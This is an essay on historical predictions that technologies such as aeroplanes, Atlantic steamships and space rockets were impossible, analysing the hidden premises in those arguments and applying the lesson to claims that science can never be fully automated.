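# Failed predictions that a technology is impossible, and what they imply for automating science

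## What it means to call a technology impossible

Eminent scientists have declared many technologies impossible. Engineers later built some of them, including the aeroplane, the Moon rocket and the nuclear reactor. Others, such as the perpetual motion machine, have never been built. A newer claim of the same kind is that machines can never do all of science.

The standard example comes from Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day. On 22 October 1903, shortly after Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had failed to launch a flying machine from a barge, Newcomb published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in the weekly magazine *The Independent*. Among the difficulties he raised was landing, since speed alone holds an aeroplane up. He asked of its owner, "How is he ever going to stop?" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*). The Wright brothers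 flew eight weeks later, on 17 December.

Newcomb argued in the article that flight would require a scientific discovery first and that clever invention would not be enough. He had made the same argument in *Is the Airship Coming?*, an earlier magazine piece. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of the article, called the outlook from his standpoint "very gloomy". Later books say he dismissed heavier-than-air flight as "utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that nobody who repeats the phrase gives a source. In the article itself, he compared flight with squaring the circle but conceded that past experience did not force the conclusion that flight was impossible. He even thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird.

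Newcomb made his firmest claim in the version of his essay that closes *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He wrote that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for long flights, and he considered the demonstration as complete as any in physics. By 1906 the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, though Newcomb may have written the sentence earlier, since the book's preface traces the essay to two different magazines. His claim covers only known means, which makes it much weaker than a claim about all possible means.

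### Five claims behind one word

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that to call something possible is to say it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines, often loosely, which facts those are. His example is speaking Finnish, which an ape cannot do given its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak it given his own larynx and nervous system, but not given the further fact that he had never had a lesson. Both answers about Lewis are right, and the mistake is to waver between them. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects to the theory if "compatible" means logically compatible, because never having learnt Finnish does not logically prevent anyone from speaking it. This objection is easy to meet in the case of technology, because nearly everyone who argues about machines also holds the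 laws of nature fixed.

Lewis's account gives a way to sort what people mean when they call a technology impossible. Five claims are common, and each holds more facts fixed than the one before.

A goal may be impossible because it contradicts logic or mathematics. For example, nobody can square the circle, which means using only a straightedge and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. This has been proved, so only an error in the proof could refute it, not an experiment. Such a proof applies only to the tools it specifies. Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can trisect every angle with a straightedge and compass, but the ancient Greeks knew how to do it using a ruler with two marks on it. The claim that "trisecting the angle is impossible" is therefore too broad unless it specifies the tools.

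A goal may violate physical law. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) gives the example of accelerating a particle with mass past the speed of light, which special relativity rules out. A repeatable measurement of such a particle moving faster than light would refute the claim. Hossenfelder adds that "no proof is ever better than its assumptions", and that nobody can verify a physical theory once and for all, so we can only say what is true to our best current knowledge. That is correct, but it applies equally to all of physics, including the parts engineers rely on to build bridges, so it gives no special reason to expect faster-than-light travel. It matters more how thoroughly physicists have tested the law and whether the proposed machine falls within the tested range.

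Calling a technology impossible can mean that it cannot be built with known means. To refute such a claim, someone has to succeed with the means that existed when it was made. In the nineteenth century the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, but never finished it. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), said this was because the workshops of the time could not cut gears precisely enough. The electronic computers of the 1940s did what Babbage had wanted and far more, but they do not show whether Victorian workshops could have cut the gears he needed. The Wrights, however, used a petrol engine, wings and propellers, all of them known in 1903, so their success counted against even Newcomb's carefully limited claim.

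A technology may be called impossible because it would cost too much. A few years after the first flights, another astronomer, William H. Pickering, accepted that an aeroplane might one day cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers. But he thought, Clarke reports, that only a capitalist rich enough to own a yacht could afford the trip. Because his claim was about price, it took fares that ordinary travellers could afford, rather than a single crossing, to refute it. At the extreme, a goal may require more resources than physical law allows. Hossenfelder cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter would not register one graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, in the lifetime of the universe, and that improving the detector would make it collapse into a black hole.

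Last, calling a technology impossible may mean only that it is not near. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket able to hit a city with an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union flew a rocket of intercontinental range twelve years later, in 1957, but "many years" is too vague for that to clearly refute him. A vague forecast can still do harm. Bush advised leaving such rockets "out of our thinking", and Clarke complained that the Pentagon all but abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years.

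Strictly speaking, to call a goal impossible is to claim that no means can reach it. Only the claims from logic and from physical law qualify. The other three may be true, and may be more useful to someone with a budget to spend, but they stop being true as tools, prices and dates change. Much of the confusion in this field comes from people who have evidence for a weaker claim but announce a stronger one.

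### The form of the argument

People who wrongly call a technology impossible usually start from a true law or observation and add, without noticing, an assumption about how anyone would attempt it. Magnetic levitation is an unusually clear example because the law involved is a theorem.

Samuel Earnshaw published it in 1842. Berry and Geim (1997), in *Of flying frogs and levitrons*, state it with care: no stationary object consisting of charges, magnets and masses in a fixed configuration can rest in stable equilibrium under static electric, magnetic or gravitational forces. The proof is short. An object rests stably only where its energy E is at a minimum, so that a nudge in any direction costs energy. But for forces of this kind E obeys Laplace's equation,

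∂²E/∂x² + ∂²E/∂y² + ∂²E/∂z² = 0.

The three terms measure how the energy curves along the three directions of space. They add up to zero, so if the energy curves upward in one direction it must curve downward in another. The object is therefore at a saddle point rather than a minimum of the energy, so it slides away.

Magnets can hold objects in the air without contradicting Earnshaw's theorem. In 1983 Roy Harrigan, an inventor from Vermont, patented a magnetic top that hovers over a magnetic base for as long as it spins fast enough. Later, Geim and colleagues floated hazelnuts, drops of water and a live frog in a field of about 16 tesla. Some magnetic trains ride on electromagnets whose strength a control system constantly adjusts. Gibbs and Geim (1997) write in *Is Magnetic Levitation Possible?* that a theorem has no real exceptions, only ways around it that violate its assumptions. Here,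 the top is not stationary, the train's magnets do not keep a fixed strength, and the frog is diamagnetic, which means it has no magnetism of its own but the field induces a weak magnetism in it, pointing the opposite way. The frog's magnetic energy therefore depends on the square of the field strength, B². Berry and Geim show that the curvatures of B² add up to zero or more, so the energy can form a bowl that holds the frog in place.

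Set out in steps, the faulty argument runs as follows:

1. No device of a certain kind can reach the goal. (The law, and it is true.)
2. Any device that might reach the goal is of that kind. (The hidden premise.)
3. So no device can reach the goal.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion depends on the second step, for which people seldom offer evidence. That step is a claim about every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, so one working counterexample refutes it without refuting the law. Newcomb's argument about size has the same structure, since he applied a true law about weight and wing area to machines of a single design. An argument does not need the second step if its law concerns the result itself. For example, conservation of energy rules out an engine that runs forever without a source of energy, whatever its design.

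Physicists are used to reading such results, which they call no-go theorems, as lists of conditions. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that certain assumptions are jointly incompatible with a theory's predictions, so at least one of them must be given up. Read this way, Earnshaw's theorem shows how a magnet can be made to levitate, by having something in the system move, vary or respond. *On-axis and off-axis levitation by a rotating permanent magnet* (2025) analyses a recently discovered way to do this, in which one fast-rotating magnet keeps another afloat.

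Gray's popular account, *Ignorance = Maglev = Bliss* (2004), claims that Harrigan succeeded because he had never heard of the theorem, that physicists had missed the loopholes through "the power of negative thinking", and that it is better to assume that a thing can be done. This is unfair to the physicists, since Gibbs and Geim cite a 1939 paper on the free suspension of bodies in electric and magnetic fields. It also understates how useful the theory was. Berry and Geim calculated that their magnet would hold an object stably only within a zone two centimetres high, and a small plastic sphere floated almost exactly there. They also proved that paramagnetic materials, which a field attracts, cannot levitate stably in this way. When they tried aluminium and brass, the samples slid against the wall of the coil.

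### Clarke's law and his two kinds of failure

Clarke's first law is the best-known rule of thumb about such predictions: a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who calls something possible "is almost certainly right", but one who calls it impossible "is very probably wrong". Clarke thought that knowing a subject very well can limit the imagination.

He also divided the errors into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Newcomb is Clarke's main example, because earlier students of flight had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster handles the available facts correctly, but the vital fact is still undiscovered and he does not admit that it might exist. Clarke found this second kind less blameworthy. He cited the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody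 could ever learn what the stars are made of.

The distinction fits the three-step argument. In a failure of nerve, the hidden premise is already false on the evidence of the day, and a critic who reads the right literature can show it. In a failure of imagination, only a later discovery shows that the premise is false, and until then a critic can only point out that it is a premise. So the first kind of error is avoidable in a way that the second is not. Clarke's verdict on Newcomb shows that the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. He admitted that Newcomb, who had allowed for some wholly new discovery such as a way to neutralise gravity, had imagination but lacked an understanding of aerodynamics.

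Clarke's law is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Clarke collected predictions that had failed and did not count the ones that had held, so "very probably" is his impression, not a measured rate. He also mixed claims that something could not be done at all with claims about price, such as Pickering's, and timing, such as Bush's. His cases don't justify his further claim that "anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. Nothing could refute that claim, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that people didn't want the thing enough.

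### The word "full" in the full automation of science

Science is fully automated when machines carry out every step of research, from choosing the question to checking the result, and pass the work from one step to the next without needing a human. To call this impossible is to claim that no method could ever achieve it.

Full automation of science requires machines that can perform every step, so a single step that no machine can ever perform would make it impossible. Even extensive partial success therefore does not refute the claim that full automation is impossible. If machines could read the literature, design and run experiments, and write up the results, but could never choose a question worth asking, the claim would still be true.

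Newcomb's essay contains an early claim of this sort. He wrote that a bird has a brain and nervous system, and that since nobody can give these to a machine, a man must ride along to supply them. The Wright brothers' flight did not refute this, because one of the brothers was at the controls. A sceptic about fully automatic flight could reasonably have remained one after watching it. The claim was refuted only when aircraft could steer and land themselves.

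A sceptic needs only one step that machines cannot perform, but has to show that every possible machine will fail at it, including machines nobody has designed. Arguments for this often rely on hidden premises. The fact that no machine performs a step today supports only a claim about known means. The fact that a human performs it now is not enough either, because a law may require a human signature, people may be cheaper, or scientists may enjoy the work.

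Automating some steps of science can weaken the arguments that full automation is impossible more than it weakens the claim itself. If a sceptic names a step in advance and explains why no machine could do it, a machine that does it refutes the explanation. The sceptic can still maintain the claim by naming another step, but needs a new argument. A sceptic who never names a step can always point to whatever machines have not yet done, so only full automation could prove that sceptic wrong.

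## Arguments from size: steamships and flying machines

When an object gets bigger without changing shape, its surface area grows as the square of its length and its weight as the cube. This relationship, the square–cube law, is undisputed. In nineteenth-century arguments about transport, it supported the case for ocean steamships but seemed to rule out aeroplanes.

### Coal for the Atlantic

A steamship has to carry its own fuel, and the engines of the 1830s burned so much coal that a hull seemed too small to hold enough to cross the Atlantic. Dionysius Lardner, a clergyman and well-known writer on steam power, made this argument publicly. According to *The Steamship Great Western* (Farr, 1963), he was reported to have said in a lecture at Liverpool in December 1835 that a direct voyage between New York and Liverpool was "perfectly chimerical", no more sensible than a voyage to the Moon.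 He was milder at Bristol the following August, when he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that he had nothing against Atlantic steam passages but urged great caution. He calculated that a steamer could run at most 2,080 miles before it needed more coal.

Lardner based the figure on the mail packets that steamed between Falmouth and Corfu. Their records showed how much work a ton of coal did in moving a ship, which he called its "locomotive duty", and he used this to work out the longest possible run. New York is more than 3,000 miles from Bristol, so his limit ruled out a direct voyage, though it would have allowed a ship to cross from the west of Ireland to Newfoundland and take on more coal there.

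Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, was in the audience and was already building a ship for the route. He pointed out errors in the calculation. He said the old Corfu packets averaged no more than 7¼ miles an hour, while a ship of the latest design could easily do nine or ten. The correction was fair, but a ship that steamed for the same number of hours at ten miles an hour would cover about 2,870 miles and still stop short of New York.

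Size supplied the rest. The coal a ship can carry depends on her volume, so it grows as the cube of her length. The water's resistance at a given speed depends mainly on the surface of the hull, so it grows roughly as the square, and the coal she burns per mile grows with it. Her range is the coal aboard divided by the coal burned per mile:

range ∝ length³ / length² = length.

A ship twice as long can therefore steam about twice as far. Junius Smith, an American merchant in London who was promoting a rival line, had reached the same conclusion.

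Brunel's *Great Western* was 236 feet long. Farr says her bunkers held 800 tons of coal, which her builders thought enough for 25 days at full speed. She left Bristol on 8 April 1838 with only 600 tons, because a gale had interrupted the loading, and reached New York in fifteen days with about 200 tons left. She carried only seven passengers, because a fire on board a week earlier had frightened off about fifty others.

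The *Sirius*, a packet from the Cork–London run that Smith's company had chartered, arrived on the morning of the same day, ahead of the *Great Western*. She had slightly more than half the larger ship's tonnage, and her record for the crossing lasted about eight hours, according to Invention & Technology's *The Annihilation Of Time And Space*. Her voyage showed that a new ship of ordinary size could just manage the crossing from Cork, so Lardner's figures were too pessimistic even before anyone built a bigger hull. This complicates the usual story, in which Brunel prevailed because he understood the square–cube law and Lardner did not. Lardner had also assumed, without saying so, that the next steamers would be about as small, slow and wasteful of coal as the packets he had records for.

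People disputed whether Lardner had ever called the crossing impossible. Scientific American's *Scientific Papers—Dr. Lardner and Newspapers* (1853) flatly denied that he had. It cited a report in the London *Times* in which Lardner told his Bristol audience that the voyage was practicable, and argued that he had doubted only whether long steam voyages could be regular enough to pay without a large government subsidy. The Spectator recalled in the same year that Lardner had defended himself in much the same way. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* referred doubters to pages 295 to 297 of his book.

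Lardner's denial goes too far. He does not address the Liverpool report or the 2,080-mile limit, and he relies on pages from the book's latest edition, which he could have revised after the crossing. Most likely he did say that a direct voyage was beyond the steamers of 1835, and later remembered only his claim about money. That claim held up rather well, since the United States had just increased its subsidy to the Collins line of Atlantic steamers.

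By then a Louisville newspaper had already used the legend of Lardner's blunder to defend the *Ericsson*, a new ship driven by hot air instead of steam, against scientists who doubted it. Scientific American replied that the ship had taken about three times as long as the steamship *Baltic* to get from New York to Alexandria. The doubters were right this time, and the ship's owners soon replaced its hot-air engines with steam engines.

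### LeConte's fifty pounds

For flight, the square–cube law seemed to work the other way. Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, published the most orderly version of the argument in *The Problem of a Flying-Machine*, in *Popular Science Monthly*, for November 1888. It runs as follows:

1. No flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds. Nature has tried hard to go further and has failed, so this must be close to the limit for animals.
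2. An animal's body is a far more effective machine than any that people can hope to build, so the limit for a flying machine cannot be higher.
3. A flying machine, with its fuel and its engineer, must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.
4. Therefore a machine that raises, sustains and propels itself in the air is "physically impossible".

The estimate of the machine's weight was sound, even generous, since the Wrights' 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. The problem is with the claims about animals.

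LeConte's limit of fifty pounds is roughly right for living birds, but he treated a fact about existing animals as a law of nature. Palaeontologists have since found the bones of *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile that many of them think weighed more than 400 pounds. A flying animal must also feed itself, breed and take off on its own legs, none of which a machine launched from a rail has to do.

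The comparison between animals and engines was weaker still. An animal may get more work from a pound of food than an engine gets from a pound of coal, but a short flight depends mostly on the motor's power relative to its weight. Octave Chanute, a railway engineer who had become the leading historian of attempts to fly, reports in the *Conclusion* to *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) that the lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, against about 20 for a bird's flight muscles in ordinary flight. LeConte's premise was true by a wide margin when he published it. Within a few years, Lawrence Hargrave had built a steam engine that weighed 10.7 pounds per horsepower, and Hiram Maxim one that weighed 8. These engines produced more power for their weight than a bird's flight muscles do, except during the brief effort of takeoff.

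Experiments also changed the estimate of how much power flight needs. Samuel Langley, then an astronomer near Pittsburgh, mounted flat plates on a long rotating arm and measured the air's force on them. In the best case, with the plate tilted two degrees, one horsepower held up 209 pounds. This figure left out the drag of a frame, a car or an engine. Chanute used tests of complete models to put the practical figure at about 100 pounds per horsepower.

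LeConte read Langley's results and withdrew the word "impossible" in *New Lights on the Problem of Flying* (1894), published in the same magazine. He still doubted that anyone could keep a machine stable in the air and steer it. This was a much better objection than his first. Even Chanute, who believed in flight, listed ten problems that builders of a flying machine had to solve and called balance the most important and difficult of those remaining.

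### Newcomb doubles the machine

Simon Newcomb revived the argument from size seven years after LeConte had dropped it, but did not rely on a maximum weight for animals. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, he asked readers to imagine two flying machines that are identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing surface. Its engine is more than four times as powerful, but less than eight times. Making the wings thinner would save weight but weaken them. Newcomb concluded that the smaller the machine, the greater its advantage, so a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

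Newcomb repeated the argument in the *Independent* in October 1903 with a more vivid example. An inventor builds a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case, which can fly around a room carrying a button. He doubles its size, and it can carry two or three buttons, perhaps four. Newcomb asked how many times the inventor could repeat this before the machine fell "as an inert mass".

Langley had already refuted the forecast about the watchmaker. In May 1896 one of his steam-driven models, which weighed about 25 pounds and carried no pilot, flew more than half a mile over the Potomac. Newcomb lived in Washington and was writing about aeroplanes five years later, so he could easily have known about the flight.

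Newcomb also said that a man-carrying machine would need a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. No such metal existed. Newcomb had assumed that the strength must come from the material, but the Wrights got much of it from the layout of the frame. They stretched cloth over wooden ribs and joined an upper and a lower wing with struts and diagonal wires, as in a bridge, so that the depth of the whole frame made it stiff. Their wings were also much smaller than Newcomb's sheet, with an area of about 47 square metres instead of 400.

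Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had already answered Newcomb's argument from size. He pointed out that an inventor who wants to lift more can change the model so that it works like a number of small machines joined together, instead of enlarging it. In his reply, printed in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb conceded that the objection was "quite true" and that his law applied only to two machines built on the same model throughout. He then asked how anyone could combine the forces of ten thousand watch-sized flyers. The question was fair, but a law limited to machines of the same model could not show that no model would work.

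### The missing speed

Bell's answer was about the shape of the machine. The argument also has a gap in its physics, which shows in the equation for the lift of a wing:

L = ½ρV²SC.

Here L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, V the speed of the wing through the air and S the area of the wing. C, the lift coefficient, depends on the wing's shape and the angle at which it meets the air. Newcomb accounted for S but left out V, so he implicitly assumed that both machines fly at the same speed. In that case, the larger one does have only four times the lift for eight times the weight. But lift grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can make up the difference by flying faster.

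Earlier in the same essay, he had explained that for a plane at any given tilt one can calculate a speed that will let it bear "any required weight". In his example, a plane ten feet square carries a man at a few hundred feet a second. Yet a few pages later he left out speed and wrote that the supporting power of the air increases only as the square of the machine's dimensions. Chanute accepted that weight grows as the cube and advised inventors to build small for that reason, but he also noted that a small wing at high speed can hold up as much as a larger one at low speed.

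The Wright Flyer of December 1903 shows how the numbers come out. Its wings had an area of 510 square feet, or 47.4 square metres. With the pilot it weighed about 750 pounds, which is a force of some 3,340 newtons. Orville Wright recalled in *How We Made the First Flight* (1913) that on its first flight the machine advanced over the ground at only ten feet a second, against a wind of more than 35. Its speed through the air was therefore about 45 feet a second, or 13.7 metres a second (31 miles an hour). With air at the standard density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre,

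½ρV² = ½ × 1.225 × 13.7² ≈ 115 newtons per square metre,

and over the whole wing this comes to 115 × 47.4 ≈ 5,450 newtons. To hold the machine up, C had to be 3,340 / 5,450, or about 0.6. A curved wing of this kind can reach a value of about 1 before the airflow breaks away and the lift collapses, so the Flyer had something in reserve. At half the speed it would have needed a C of about 2.4, which no plain wing can supply.

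A 12-horsepower petrol engine was enough to keep up that speed. Each horsepower carried about 62 pounds, well below the 100 pounds that Chanute had thought possible for an aeroplane. The engine weighed around 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower. Nine years earlier, Chanute had written that motors of 10 to 15 pounds per horsepower might suffice if inventors could solve the other problems.

### What survives of the argument

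Newcomb was right that size makes flight harder. If an engineer doubles the Flyer in every dimension and keeps the wing at the same angle to the air, the weight rises eightfold but the wing area only fourfold. The square of the speed must therefore double, so the speed must rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Drag remains the same fraction of lift, so it also rises eightfold. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so it rises by a factor of 8√2, or about 11.3.

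| | 1903 Flyer | Same design, doubled | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing area (square feet) | 510 | 2,040 | 4 |
| Weight (pounds) | 750 | 6,000 | 8 |
| Speed through the air (miles an hour) | 31 | 43 | 1.4 |
| Power (horsepower) | 12 | 136 | 11.3 |
| Pounds carried per horsepower | 62 | 44 | 0.7 |

The doubled machine needs about 1.4 times as much power per pound, and it has to take off and land faster. The stress in its wooden spars also doubles, because each spar carries eight times the load with only four times the cross-section. Langley ran into this difficulty when he enlarged his successful models about four times to carry a man. The resulting machine fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again in December. He blamed the launching gear, but the frame was also weak for its size.

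Engineers can tolerate these disadvantages, and some things get easier as a machine grows. The pilot weighs the same in a large aeroplane as in a small one, and a large engine can be lighter per horsepower than a very small one. Above all, engineers can change the design as they make it larger. A fully loaded Boeing 747-400 weighs more than a thousand times as much as the Flyer but has only about eleven times the wing area, so each square foot of wing carries roughly a hundred times as much. Its take-off speed is about six times the Flyer's, which accounts for a factor of more than thirty, and flaps that extend and curve the wing account for most of the rest.

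Even people who expected flight to succeed underestimated how far these remedies would go. Chanute, in Popular Science Monthly (1904), surveyed the state of aeronautics three months after the Wrights' first flights. He thought flying machines would be fast and useful for sport but would never be commercial carriers. He argued that they would have to stay small because, for the same design, weight increases as the cube of the dimensions and the supporting surface only as the square. He knew this law had not prevented flight, but he still expected it to prevent airliners, and his argument again assumed that the design would stay the same.

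Newcomb applied the law correctly to airships. A balloon floats, so its lifting power grows as the cube of its size, like a ship's, while air resistance grows only as the square. He therefore suggested that anyone who wanted to travel by air should build an airship at least 200 feet in diameter and four or five times as long. The *Hindenburg* of 1936 was thinner than he had proposed but a little over 800 feet long. It carried paying passengers across the Atlantic three years before aeroplanes offered a regular service.

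### How to stop

Newcomb's objection about landing, which Futility Closet reprints, neglects the same quantities. He pictured the owner of a flying machine travelling at several hundred feet a second and falling "a dead mass" once he stopped. He took that speed from his example of a flat, square plane tilted by only two or three parts in a hundred, which is a very poor wing. The Flyer's long, curved wings met the air at a steeper angle and needed a speed of 45 feet a second.

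A pilot slows down by raising the nose. This increases C, so the wing can carry the same weight at a lower speed, and it also increases drag, which slows the machine further. If the Flyer's C rose from 0.6 to 1, the speed it needed would fall from 31 to about 24 miles an hour, and a headwind like the one at Kitty Hawk would cancel most of the remaining speed over the ground. Newcomb considered this manoeuvre but counted the added resistance as a drawback, although it helps a pilot who is trying to stop.

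Glider pilots had by then landed thousands of times. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made some 2,000 glides between 1891 and his death in a crash in 1896, and usually landed on his feet. An aeroplane whose engine fails can also trade height for speed and glide down under control, rather than drop like a wounded bird as Newcomb feared. It still needs somewhere suitable to land. Chanute had listed "alighting safely anywhere" among his unsolved problems in 1894, complaining that most designers had passed over it, and most aeroplanes still can't do it.

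### Balance, and better numbers

Chanute found that problems with balance had caused almost every failure in practical experiments. A bird balances by constant small movements, but he thought a machine would need a steadier arrangement, automatic if possible. Like many others at the time, he was looking for an aeroplane that would right itself.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, began by reading everything in print on flight. *The Wright Brothers* names Lilienthal's writings as one basis of their studies and Langley's work as a source of their confidence that flight was possible. The brothers decided that the pilot should balance the machine. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body, which works only on a small machine. The Wrights ran cables to the wingtips so the pilot could twist the wings. The side that met the air at a steeper angle gained lift and rose.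 A movable surface in front of the wings raised or lowered the nose.

Twisting the wings gave one wing more lift but also more drag, so that wing fell back and the brothers' 1901 glider sometimes swung the wrong way in a turn. In 1902 they added a vertical tail, made it movable and linked it to the cables that twisted the wings. The pilot could now control roll, pitch and yaw, and the brothers made hundreds of practice glides before fitting an engine.

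Newcomb counted the pilot as 150 pounds of "dead weight" that a bird does not have to carry, though he also described the pilot as the machine's brain. The Wrights took that role more seriously than he did. Their pilot added weight but also provided the control that other machines lacked.

The brothers also found that the published figures for lift were wrong, or at least wrong for their wings. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a six-foot wooden wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wing shapes on balances made partly from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. Long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones. They also corrected a constant in the lift equation, roughly equivalent to half the air density (½ρ) in the modern version. Engineers had used 0.005 since the eighteenth century, but the Wrights arrived at about 0.0033,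 close to a value Langley had already measured. The old constant alone made designers overestimate lift by about 50%.

Because of this error, anyone who trusted the old tables expected too much lift and built the wing too small. The machine then performed badly, which looked like evidence that flight was harder than theory suggested. Better measurements lowered the expected lift but also made success possible, because the brothers now knew how large a wing to build.

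### Fifty years and ten million

In 1901, before their wind tunnel experiments, the Wright brothers were close to despair. Wilbur told Orville that year that men would not fly for fifty years, as he recalled in a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France. The brothers flew in 1903, and Wilbur said he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since. His forecast was about timing, and it was off by a factor of about twenty-five, although he knew more about gliders than almost anyone else alive. He had good reason to be pessimistic in 1901, because his data were wrong and he did not know why.

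*The New York Times* went much further in an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, published on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's man-carrying machine first fell into the river. It suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might take "from one million to ten million years" to develop a machine that really flew. The Wrights flew theirs 69 days after the editorial appeared.

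People usually quote the number as a joke and leave out the reasoning. The editorial argued that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flyer, and one with no wings needed ten thousand, then people, who have no wings and cannot grow them, should expect to need far longer. The writer multiplied the figures by a thousand without explaining why, and was plainly joking in part. But the comparison is a mistake, because evolution works through small changes over generations, each of which has to leave the animal able to survive, whereas an engineer can test 200 wings in one autumn, discard nearly all of them and copy the best one.

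The Times editorial drew its conclusion about all flying machines from the failure of one. It added the condition that the inventors would meanwhile have to get rid of the existing relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials. LeConte and Newcomb had relied on the same belief, that metal and wood cannot match a bird's body. Chanute's figures for engines had undermined this belief nine years earlier, and he had also observed that steel, bamboo and light woods should be suitable for the frame.

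Anyone who followed the subject closely had better information. On 24 October, two days after Newcomb's article appeared in the *Independent*, Octave Chanute wrote to Wilbur Wright of his "very pleasant excitement" at the brothers' progress and made plans to attend their trials (Chanute, 1903). But few people outside a small circle of enthusiasts knew of the Wrights' results, and newspaper readers knew mainly about Langley.

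Newcomb was slow to change his mind. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) described his new article on the prospects of flying as a good deal less hopeful than the general belief that it had made great practical progress. He died the following year. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) raised the question of what Newcomb would have said. Newcomb had claimed that men would need a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or some way to reverse gravity, before they could fly long distances. Atwood's aeroplane was made of wood, metal and canvas, and it used no new force.

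## Arguments from fuel: rockets and space travel

A rocket has to carry its own fuel and the oxygen to burn it, so critics of space travel usually argued that the fuel would weigh too much. The most famous attack on rockets contained no arithmetic. The critics who did calculate got most of their arithmetic right, but they worked out how badly one poor design would perform and took the answer as a limit on every design, as Newcomb did with his doubled flying machine.

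### Something to push against

Robert Goddard, a physicist in Massachusetts, wanted to send instruments higher than the 20 miles or so that balloons could reach. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919) he calculated how heavy a rocket would need to be. Near the end he added that one weighing eight or ten tons could carry enough flash powder to the dark face of the new Moon for astronomers to see the explosion.

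Newspapers focused on the idea of sending a rocket to the Moon. *A Severe Stain on Credulity*, an unsigned New York Times editorial of 13 January 1920, accepted that Goddard's rocket would work in the atmosphere but denied that firing more charges in space could speed it up. It mocked Goddard for seeming to overlook "the need to have something better than a vacuum against which to react". It conceded that a rocket might still reach the Moon if it gained enough speed before leaving the air.

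The author was right that a rocket needs something to push against, but wrong to assume that this must be the air outside. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust. The engine drives the gas backwards, and the gas drives the engine forwards with equal force. Air reduces the thrust a little, because its pressure resists the gas leaving the nozzle.

Goddard had already tested whether expelled gas produces thrust in a vacuum. He hung a small steel gun from a spring inside a sealed pipe, pumped out the air, fired the gun and recorded its recoil on smoked glass. He also measured the push from gas rebounding inside the pipe, which could have skewed the result. The gas left the gun about as fast as it did in air. Goddard (1921) replied to his critics in *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, reporting that the recoil was even greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure.

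The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. NASA's *95 Years Ago* quotes the correction's conclusion that further experiments had confirmed Newton and that it was "now definitely established" that a rocket works in a vacuum. The publication that prompted the 1920 editorial already contained Goddard's vacuum results, although the correction's wording suggests that the question was still open then. Goddard had died in 1945. According to Astronautics Now, the newspapers' attacks had made him secretive, which harmed American rocketry.

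### Bickerton's calories

A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught the physicist Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, made a much more serious argument in 1926. As Clarke reports it, he reasoned as follows:

1. To escape the Earth's gravity, a projectile needs a speed of seven miles a second.
2. At that speed, each gram of it has an energy of motion equal to 15,180 calories.
3. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500 calories a gram.
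4. So even with nothing else to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape.

The figures are correct. Seven miles a second is about 11.3 kilometres a second, which gives a kinetic energy (½v²) of about 63,500 joules, or 15,200 calories, per gram. Clarke objected that kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more energy than nitroglycerine, which is true, but it still releases far less than 15,200 calories a gram. Even hydrogen and oxygen, one of the most energetic combinations in use, release only about 3,200. None of these fuels has enough energy to lift its own weight out of the Earth's gravity.

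Bickerton tacitly assumed that the fuel has to make the whole journey. A rocket burns most of its fuel within minutes of take-off and leaves the exhaust behind, so only the payload needs 15,000 calories a gram. As Clarke pointed out, if a pound of nitroglycerine has a tenth of the energy required, ten pounds have enough for a pound of payload. Munroe, the author of the web comic *xkcd*, calculates that sending a 65-kilogram person out of the Earth's gravity takes at least the energy in about 90 kilograms of petrol, and that the real amount depends on the means of transport.

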